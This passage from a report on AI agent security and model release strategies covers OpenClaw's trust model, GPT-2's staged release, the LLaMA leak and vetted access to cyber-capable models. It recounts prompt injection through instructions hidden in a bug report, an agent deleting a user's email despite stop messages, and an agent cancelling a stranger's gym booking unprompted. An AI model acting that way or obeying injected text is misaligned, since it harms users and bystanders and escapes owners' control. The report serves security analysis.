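Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that reaches the model. That count probably understates the danger, because OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the injection also gets the model past a login, the sandbox or another documented limit. In one case in Snyk's database, a prompt injection could make the model change settings meant only for the operator.

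Agents can also do harm without an attacker. In February, a user named Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. She had first tested this carefully on a small inbox, and it had worked. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to shorten its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait. It started deleting mail and kept going when she messaged it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

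An agent can also harm people who had no say in its use. An Australian man asked OpenClaw to book him into a gym class. According to a message that Willison quotes, the agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and reported that the man had moved from fourth place to third. TechSpot writes that nobody had asked it to do this.

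### One operator or a trusting team

OpenClaw's maintainers state whom the program is meant to protect and from whom, which the developers of most research tools never did. Their statement changed between two editions of the security documentation. The later edition, *Security trust model*, was online in September 2026.

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share a gateway | One trusted operator; a company team could share an agent if its members trusted each other | One operator or "a mutually trusting team" |
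| What people who log in may do | All count as trusted operators | Named roles can limit each teammate, but will not hold back a hostile one |
| People who do not trust each other | Need separate gateways | Need separate gateways |
| Running commands without approval | Intended | Intended |
| Prompt injection alone | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

The change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because a company team was already an accepted exception in May. By September it had become one of the two standard cases. The program still cannot protect members of a team from each other. Everyone who can message an agent can use all its powers, so a colleague who is only allowed to chat with it could get it to read any file it can open.

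The arrangement also depends on every member of a team knowing how much the others can see. UNU warns that OpenClaw by default puts everyone's messages to the agent into one conversation, so one user may be able to see another's history and access keys. According to the September documentation, an agent outside the sandbox can by default read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those with other people. An operator can turn this access off. The maintainers don't consider it a flaw because they think members of a trusting team should have nothing to hide from one another. But a personnel manager and a new intern may trust each other completely and still have files that the other should not read.

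The larger problem is that trusted people can show the agent untrusted content. A trusted accountant can forward an invoice from a stranger, and the model then reads the stranger's text. Both editions describe who may give the agent instructions, but an attacker can use prompt injection without being one of those people.

### Version 2.0 and the Trail of Bits audit

The developers released version 2026.8.1, which they call OpenClaw 2.0, at the end of August 2026. A new guided installer searches the computer for AI services the user already has, such as a ChatGPT login or a local Ollama server, and checks that the chosen model works. According to TechSpot, the developers left most other settings for later because they think the user can finish setting up the agent by talking to it. Several people can now share a live cloud session, with different levels of access.

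The release also added protections. OpenClaw now hides passwords and keys from the model and the chat history, shows where a plugin comes from before installing it, and cancels an earlier approval if an automated task changes its behaviour. But the sandbox remains off by default. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), the store for passwords and keys is not encrypted on disk. This detail deserves some caution because the source is an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register.

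The old command-line set-up kept out some of the people least able to secure the program, and anyone who got through it had at least seen that there were settings. The guided installer lets people skip most of these settings, so how well a beginner is protected now depends on the defaults.

The security company Trail of Bits also examined OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. Two were of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account from September. The auditors used AI tools to search for flaws and then reviewed the results themselves. The developers fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in a long-term release, 2026.7.33.

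Several of the causes would have been familiar to Suwansathit and colleagues. A request's permissions could get lost when the agent split the work into steps. OpenClaw sometimes had two internal names for the same thing and checked only one of them. It could check one resource and then act on another, or let a long-running task continue after the owner had withdrawn its access. In each case, one part of the program relied on a check that another part had made or that was no longer valid.

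The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits to help open-source projects. According to OpenAI, security engineers review each finding before it reaches the maintainers, which should spare them most of the worthless reports that Steinberger complained about. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the programme's first week. OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, so the audit was not entirely independent, although the auditors had no obvious reason to hide flaws that the developers were about to fix.

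The 24 vulnerabilities and the earlier 470 were counted over different periods and by different methods, and the developers had already fixed hundreds of flaws before the audit, so the lower count does not show that OpenClaw has become twenty times safer. The absence of critical findings is encouraging, but an audit of this kind mainly looks for ways around a program's protections, so a user can learn little from it about protections that are switched off.

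### Running commands without approval

OpenClaw's maintainers describe running commands without asking the owner as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience. Steinberger's list of silly reports includes one that treats the agent's ability to run commands as remote code execution. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray, but it is more persuasive for OpenClaw, because OpenClaw's gateway had a login and a person who installs an agent to do things on their computer has reason to expect it to do them.

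Asking for approval is also weaker protection than it seems. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at IBM attacked two commercial agents in 2025. One agent fixed bugs in code after a developer approved the bug report. The testers hid instructions in the report that the agent could read but the web page didn't show, so the developer approved instructions they couldn't see. The agent's makers had argued that a user who approves a report consents to whatever the agent then does. An OpenClaw owner who has to approve dozens of commands a day will probably stop reading them carefully even if nothing is hidden.

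The same tests suggest that OpenClaw's hobby origins only partly explain its problems. Both commercial agents had gone through stricter development and review, but the testers could still run their own commands on the servers behind them. One agent's command filter failed much as OpenClaw's did, because some permitted commands could start other programs. The other agent had few restrictions because its developers expected users to add their own safeguards before relying on it.

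Even so, the default conflicts with the maintainers' advice to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage it could then do. Approval and the sandbox are both off by default, so a manipulated model can run any command the owner could. It is fair to close a bug report about this as intended behaviour, but it isn't a good default for someone who has just clicked through a guided installer.

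Steinberger's reply to the paper *Agents of Chaos* has a similar weakness. In it, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad use of system commands, disabled guardrails and left the sandbox off, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He is right about the administrator rights and the disabled guardrails, but ordinary users also get an agent that can run commands without asking and has no sandbox.

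The documentation contains a stricter configuration that keeps the gateway on localhost and stops the agent from running commands or using files. An installer could start beginners with something like it and let them grant more access as they need it. Many would find the restricted agent disappointing and immediately loosen its restrictions, just as some libraries turn off PyTorch's restricted loading to keep their models working. Turning the sandbox on by default seems the better compromise, since the agent could still run commands but would have a harder time reaching the rest of the machine.

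A sandbox would not have protected Yue's inbox, however, or the other person's place in the gym queue, because in both cases the agent used access it needed for the job. Owners can reduce such damage by giving the agent its own accounts with limited permissions, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends for companies, but most people installed it to have an assistant that can work in their real email.

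## GPT-2 and LLaMA, released in stages or to researchers only

Anyone could download ROS, Ray, Ollama and OpenClaw from early on, and most of the work of protecting them came afterwards. OpenAI and Meta considered the risks of public access before they released the language models GPT-2, in 2019, and LLaMA, in 2023. They worried more about what users might do with the models than about attacks on users. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps and watched what happened between them. Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. Developers of open models have since largely given up both methods.

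### GPT-2's four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent English, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset, and published a much smaller version.

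AI researchers normally shared their models, and many disliked OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that the academic reaction was largely negative, and that some researchers claimed the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted media attention. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

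| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release, a model contract for sharing |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

Parameters are the model's weights, and a model with more of them usually writes better. OpenAI's early posts give different counts for the same three smaller models (117, 345 and 762 million). The date of the last release comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

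This is a staged release, which widens access in steps, with a decision between steps about whether to continue. Each model was a weaker version of the next, so OpenAI could look for problems with one before releasing the next. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried a higher risk of misuse than the first model but a much lower risk than the largest, and that many others could already train a similar model.

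Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger models with groups at four institutions. Under the contract, as summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report every four weeks. It also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Some partners got an interface for generating text as well as, or instead of, the model itself. In effect, the contract put in writing who the users were and what they had agreed to do, which a closed research community takes for granted.

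When a developer chooses who reviews its model, reviewers may withhold unflattering results for fear of losing access. Partly for this reason, the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

### What the nine months showed

The most influential evidence came from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three largest models, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the top two scores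 could have been due to chance, and OpenAI said this result made it more inclined to release the largest model.

An average is an imperfect measure of this risk because a propagandist can generate many stories and use the best. Nineteen readers gave the largest model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest. The survey also covered only one news topic, and its readers were fairly forgiving. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but another, who read a story from the same model, thought it "seemed very well researched". OpenAI reported that in an earlier survey with hand-picked stories, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles.

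The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting text was mostly consistent with each ideology. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one account might justify suspicion. The other two partners, at Oregon and Texas, were still working on bias and detection when OpenAI released the last GPT-2 model.

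OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. If it were wrong equally often on human and generated text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 posts on a site with a million genuine ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% accuracy or better. Its simpler detector was less accurate on larger models, falling from 88% on the smallest to 74% on the largest.

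None of these studies required a staged release, because OpenAI could have given the partners every version under contract and published nothing. Only OpenAI's monitoring of real use depended on the public having a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues watched forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people who understood little of the technology, but no significant attempt to build anything harmful. The discussion had declined by mid-May. They also found people using GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry.

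This was useful evidence about amateurs, but it could not rule out misuse by criminal groups or governments, which don't plan on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The harmlessness of a small model also could not prove that a larger one would be harmless. Solaiman and colleagues thought the bigger danger might come when somebody built an easy interface that let unskilled people produce convincing text in bulk. They couldn't predict when that would happen, and nine months was probably too short to find out.

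### The replication by two students

Two master's students at Brown University released the weights of their own version of GPT-2 between the third and fourth stages of OpenAI's release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Co-author Stefanie Tellex had also worked on the scan for exposed robots.

The students had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the published code of a similar model, Grover, and used OpenAI's short description of its training data to rebuild it from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing. On most of the standard texts they tried, their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's.

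They concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. That may be slightly overstated, since a cost of $50,000 would stop most individuals, though not companies or governments, which OpenAI's monitoring was least able to detect.

By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model of the same size and intended to publish it, but unlike the Brown students, he decided against it after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing his model would have less effect than releasing the original, but probably still some. OpenAI's delay depended on everyone who could build such a model withholding it.

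Communication between OpenAI and the groups replicating GPT-2 was poor. The Brown group tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success, and OpenAI reported that it could rarely find out how far replications had progressed. By November, other developers had released even larger models. OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

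The students' dataset, OpenWebText, was still in use after the dispute, with close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023). Replication also kept getting cheaper. Willison (2024) described a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, on a rented server with eight GPUs.

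### LLaMA's application form and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it wanted to help researchers who lacked large amounts of computing power. According to the technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2023), the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests at a tenth of its size and could run on one GPU.

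Researchers had to apply to Meta for access to LLaMA. Meta considered each case separately and accepted applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Giving an artefact only to applicants who meet stated conditions is called gated access. Successful applicants received the model's files and could run them on their own machines. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Meta hoped that outside researchers would find new ways to reduce the problems of large language models.

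Meta's restriction of LLaMA to approved users lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that a torrent appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central copy to remove. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, this one contained the whole package. The files presumably came from somebody Meta had approved, or somebody that person had shared them with. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

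One leak was enough to end Meta's control over who could use LLaMA, because every copy of the weights is complete and runs without an internet connection. Leaked weights keep working, unlike a leaked password, which its owner can change. Meta could not see who was using the copies, correct them, or switch them off. Its takedown requests could remove copies from particular websites but not from the computers of people who already had them. Revoking the licence of the person responsible for the leak would not have disabled those copies either.

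Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak. The immediate harm is unclear. Users of 4chan claimed to be running the model, and gHacks' *Brace for impact* warned that people could go on to use it for spam and phishing.

### The chance that someone leaks

Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the more partners a developer has, the more likely a model is to leak. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer gives a model to n people, and each has a probability p of leaking it, whatever the others do. One person keeps it private with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

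1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1% and there are 1,000 recipients, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%. The table shows how the chance of a leak changes with the number of recipients, and with vetting that makes each one ten times less likely to leak. The probabilities are invented.

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 0.01% |
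|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer that gives a model to ten times as many people needs vetting that is ten times better to keep the risk of a leak about the same. To keep that risk below 5% with 1,000 recipients, the developer would have to be sure that each had less than about a one in 19,500 chance of leaking the model, and no application form could establish that.

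Recipients' chances of leaking a model aren't independent. If 1,000 researchers use copies on the well-guarded servers of fifty laboratories, there may be far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a leak. But recipients also share files, and the developer may not know how many people have them. For this reason, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating unreliable for downloadable models, though she thinks it still creates a barrier. The probability of a leak also grows with time, since an old copy on a forgotten disk can leak as easily as a new one.

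The formula also applies to replication. If five groups can rebuild a withheld model and each has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A developer cannot choose who replicates its work, only who receives the model from it.

### Compression and llama.cpp

At first, people who downloaded the leaked files still needed good hardware and some skill. According to gHacks, one user reported on 4 March that the smallest LLaMA model took about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. That would fit on an expensive gaming card but not an ordinary laptop.

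Compression soon reduced the memory needed to run LLaMA. Models of the time commonly stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the 7-billion-parameter version needed about 14 gigabytes, not counting working memory. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each parameter to one of a smaller set of values. At 4 bits per parameter, which allows only 16 values, the same version needs about 3.5 gigabytes, and the 65-billion-parameter version shrinks from about 130 gigabytes to 33. The model loses some accuracy, though often not enough for a casual user to notice.

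In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the compressed models on ordinary processors, including those in laptops. It did not need a large graphics card or the Python libraries that research code usually requires. Users still had to compile it and type commands. Ollama, a later program built on llama.cpp, reduced most of that work to a single command. The original LLaMA was also awkward to talk to, because it continued text instead of answering questions. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions, at modest cost, and called the result Alpaca.

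Meta judged applicants for access to LLaMA when using the model took a researcher's skills and equipment, but within months people could use it without either. A developer who publishes weights has to consider what people will be able to do with them using tools that don't exist yet.

### From release to access

Solaiman describes six ways to release a model, based on systems from 2018 to 2022. She had led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and by then worked at Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models.

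| Release option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat program that runs the model for them | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A way for their own programs to send it requests | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
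| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Options further down the list let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give its developer less control over what they do. The options overlap. Staging is a schedule rather than a kind of access, and a developer can add a gate to any option except the last. LLaMA was both downloadable and gated until it leaked. Hosting keeps the weights on the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor users and withdraw access, but the weights can still leak. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

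In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of list leaves out whether people can use what a developer has published. They distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which also depends on resources (such as hardware and money), technical usability, and whether the system suits the user's needs, for instance by supporting their language.

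Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running the model locally takes at least eight H100 GPUs, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Storing it at its original precision takes eleven of them. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 also has open weights but runs on a personal computer, so far more people can run it at home. A model with closed weights may reach more people than either if it has a free chat page.

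An easy interface also helps people with harmful aims and few technical skills. The paper mentions applications that use image models to make sexual images of people without their consent, with minors sometimes among both the users and the victims. The users did not need to understand the models because someone else had done the technical work. OpenAI's 2019 worry about interfaces was reasonable, even though its monitoring of forums found little cause for alarm.

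### Openness and marginal risk

Supporters of open models have several arguments that don't depend on whether access restrictions work. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) collects them, following a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. Open models let outsiders reproduce research, look for security flaws and check a developer's claims. Organisations can run them privately and avoid depending on one supplier, and communities can adapt them to languages that a large company may neglect. Solaiman adds that closed models concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to build them.

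The Brown students also argued that large language models were the best defence against machine-written text, because Grover's researchers had found that such models were good at detecting it. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because a model that does not generate text was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Defenders benefited from samples of GPT-2's writing, but it is less clear that they needed its weights.

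Part of the debate about harm is over marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. Estimating it requires comparing how much of a specific harm, such as phishing, would occur with the release and without it. The figure without the release includes harm done with other models, search engines and human labour. If a criminal can already write good phishing emails with other tools, a new open model adds only the extra damage it makes possible. Comparing the model with a world that has no such tools would exaggerate the danger.

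The risk that a release adds beyond what is already available can change quickly, as it did for GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI's competitors had released nothing of the same quality to the public, so publishing the largest version might have added a good deal of risk. By November, larger models were available, and publishing GPT-2 probably added little. After LLaMA leaked, Meta could have published the same files for everyone and added almost no risk by this measure, even though its application process had failed.

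Critics can reply that each release is judged against the one before it. In the Cornell survey, credibility rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million one, and by another 0.19 to the largest. OpenAI treated 0.19 as a small increase, but the total increase over the model the public had in May was 0.84. Small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody decided to accept. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each new model with the one available at a fixed earlier date.

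Another objection concerns what counts as already available. A closed model may be just as capable as an open one, but its developer can block abusive users, whereas someone with the weights can remove the safeguards and work unobserved. An open release should therefore be compared with what a person could actually do with the closed model, allowing for tools like llama.cpp that later make open weights easier to use. If the comparison turns out to be wrong, a developer can restrict a hosted model but can't recall published weights.

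People who accept all this can still disagree about what to do. Some of the researchers Basdevant and colleagues cite want to restrict open access to highly capable models, while others think a wider range of measures would reduce harm without giving up the benefits. Solaiman cites a survey in which language researchers split about evenly on whether developers bear ethical responsibility for misuse of a published system. The marginal-risk test does not settle whether they do, but it is still better than asking whether a model could ever do harm, because almost any useful model could.

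### Open weights in 2026

Open-weight developers now commonly release a model to everyone at once. OpenAI did this with Privacy Filter in April 2026, and anyone can download Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen models without explaining their research. Many releases include several sizes on the same day, whereas OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. The training data often stays private, so most of these models are downloadable in Solaiman's sense but not fully open.

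The hardware needed is also modest by the standards of 2019. In November 2026 Willison wrote about using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on his laptop. That model has about 18 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI held back.

Some developers check their models before publishing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and the Arc Institute did with the biology model Evo 2. Developers who want to keep control of a model after release tend to keep its weights private. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra, which let them offer the models to vetted users.

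## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, offered to vetted users

Meta lost control of LLaMA because users had copies of the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy.

A model is both a file that people can read and copy and a tool they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the file. Shevlane doubted that a developer could achieve the same by publishing only part of the file. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by leaving out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

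Structured access needs two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, determines who may use a model and for what. A developer can apply these by training the model to refuse some requests or by rejecting some applicants. The second kind stops users from altering the model or making their own version without the restrictions. Keeping the weights private largely prevents this, although a user can still train another model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation.

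As with any hosted model, the developer can monitor use, close accounts, and withdraw a single ability that turns out to be harmful. None of this helps if someone steals the weights. Partly for that reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, treats restricting access to vetted users as one layer of protection among several.

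### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model is also very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers not committed to deploying them safely. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before that happened.

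The defenders got access through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provided independent evidence for the restriction. In its April test, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, by the journalist Shah (2026), reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

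With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. The results also don't show how the model would do against a real network with staff watching for intruders. But a model that can carry out a whole attack could supply skills an attacker lacks, which is a better reason to restrict it than a long list of bugs. Epoch AI, a research group that gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

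In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were chosen because a successful attack on each one's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so the selection also considered whether an organisation could prevent others from using its access.

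### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the same post, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and some biological work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had expanded access from a handful of approved organisations to the public.

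The safeguards on Fable 5 seem to have been strong but imprecise, since Anthropic acknowledged that many users found them too broad. Making them more precise is hard because a defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous may ask for the same exploit as an attacker.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same underlying model, according to TechSpot. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some high-risk work, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is only for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic can widen access by changing who gets which version, without training a weaker model for the public as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

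The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. That could mean the filters had become more accurate or let more through. Anthropic says they are as robust as before, but that is its own assessment. Users outside the restricted fields may lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On one benchmark of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

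Anthropic also lets some business customers use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, which has the model scan their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't talk to the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output. This is a narrower form of structured access than Shevlane's main examples, and it seems well suited to people who need a fix and have no security team. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who scans someone else's code, so the tool's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own.

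### Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

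The public version of Astra does defensive work but refuses advanced cyber requests. In tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The 8.5% it did not refuse would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying, so the safeguard also relies on OpenAI noticing the failed attempts and closing the account.

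At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, once it was confident that the model was properly calibrated.

Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, for jobs such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red gives them models trained for security work, including penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

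OpenAI tested the tiers on the riskiest requests, such as chaining several exploits together and getting around logins. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its public safeguards and 2% under Blue. Blue was hardly more permissive than the public version for this kind of work, but the test did not cover the everyday defensive jobs that Blue is for.

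On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a limited number of Red customers. The model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The table shows how each company divided access that month.

| Route | Who can use it | Security work it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | The public | Blocks penetration testing and exploit writing |
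| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.2 scans their code and suggests patches |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Direct use with fewer restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Defensive tasks; refuses advanced requests |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Defensive tasks with adjusted safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Approved security testers | Specialised models for authorised attacks and exploit testing |

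### How much time a restricted stage buys

Releasing a model first to vetted users gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can get a similar model without restrictions, most likely one with open weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July, AISI found that two leading Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

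If those figures hold for Mythos Preview, a comparable open model would appear between early August and early November 2026. Defenders admitted after April had a shorter head start.

| Defenders admitted | Time left if the lag is 4 months | Time left if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April: first Glasswing partners | 122 days | 214 days |
| 2 June: about 150 more organisations | 66 days | 158 days |
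| 21 August: Claude Security customers | None | 78 days |

These are rough limits, not a record of when an open model caught up. The lag is an average of past gaps, and the next gap could be longer if open-weight developers run short of computing power or keep their best models private. It could also be longer because outsiders can't easily distil a model they aren't allowed to use. AISI's range covers only two models. Models with the same benchmark score may also not be equally useful in a real attack, especially if one developer has trained its model for such tests.

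Closed rivals can catch up sooner. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step simulation in 7 of 10 attempts, one more than the improved Mythos Preview, and Sol was in use by August. Catching up matters less for safety if the rival also restricts its model, as OpenAI did. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

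Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and patching them. Users then have to install the patches. When the US government listed the browser flaw in Ray as exploited, the fix had been out for almost nine months, longer than the head start in either column of the table. A restricted stage therefore helps most with software that a few organisations can patch quickly for everyone, such as cloud services and browsers that update themselves, and does little for servers that nobody maintains.

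### Defenders without access

The obvious objection to Glasswing is that it favoured companies that already had excellent security teams. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes it as limited to "a few major technology companies". That description omits more than 40 smaller participants, but most of the world's defenders were still not included. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

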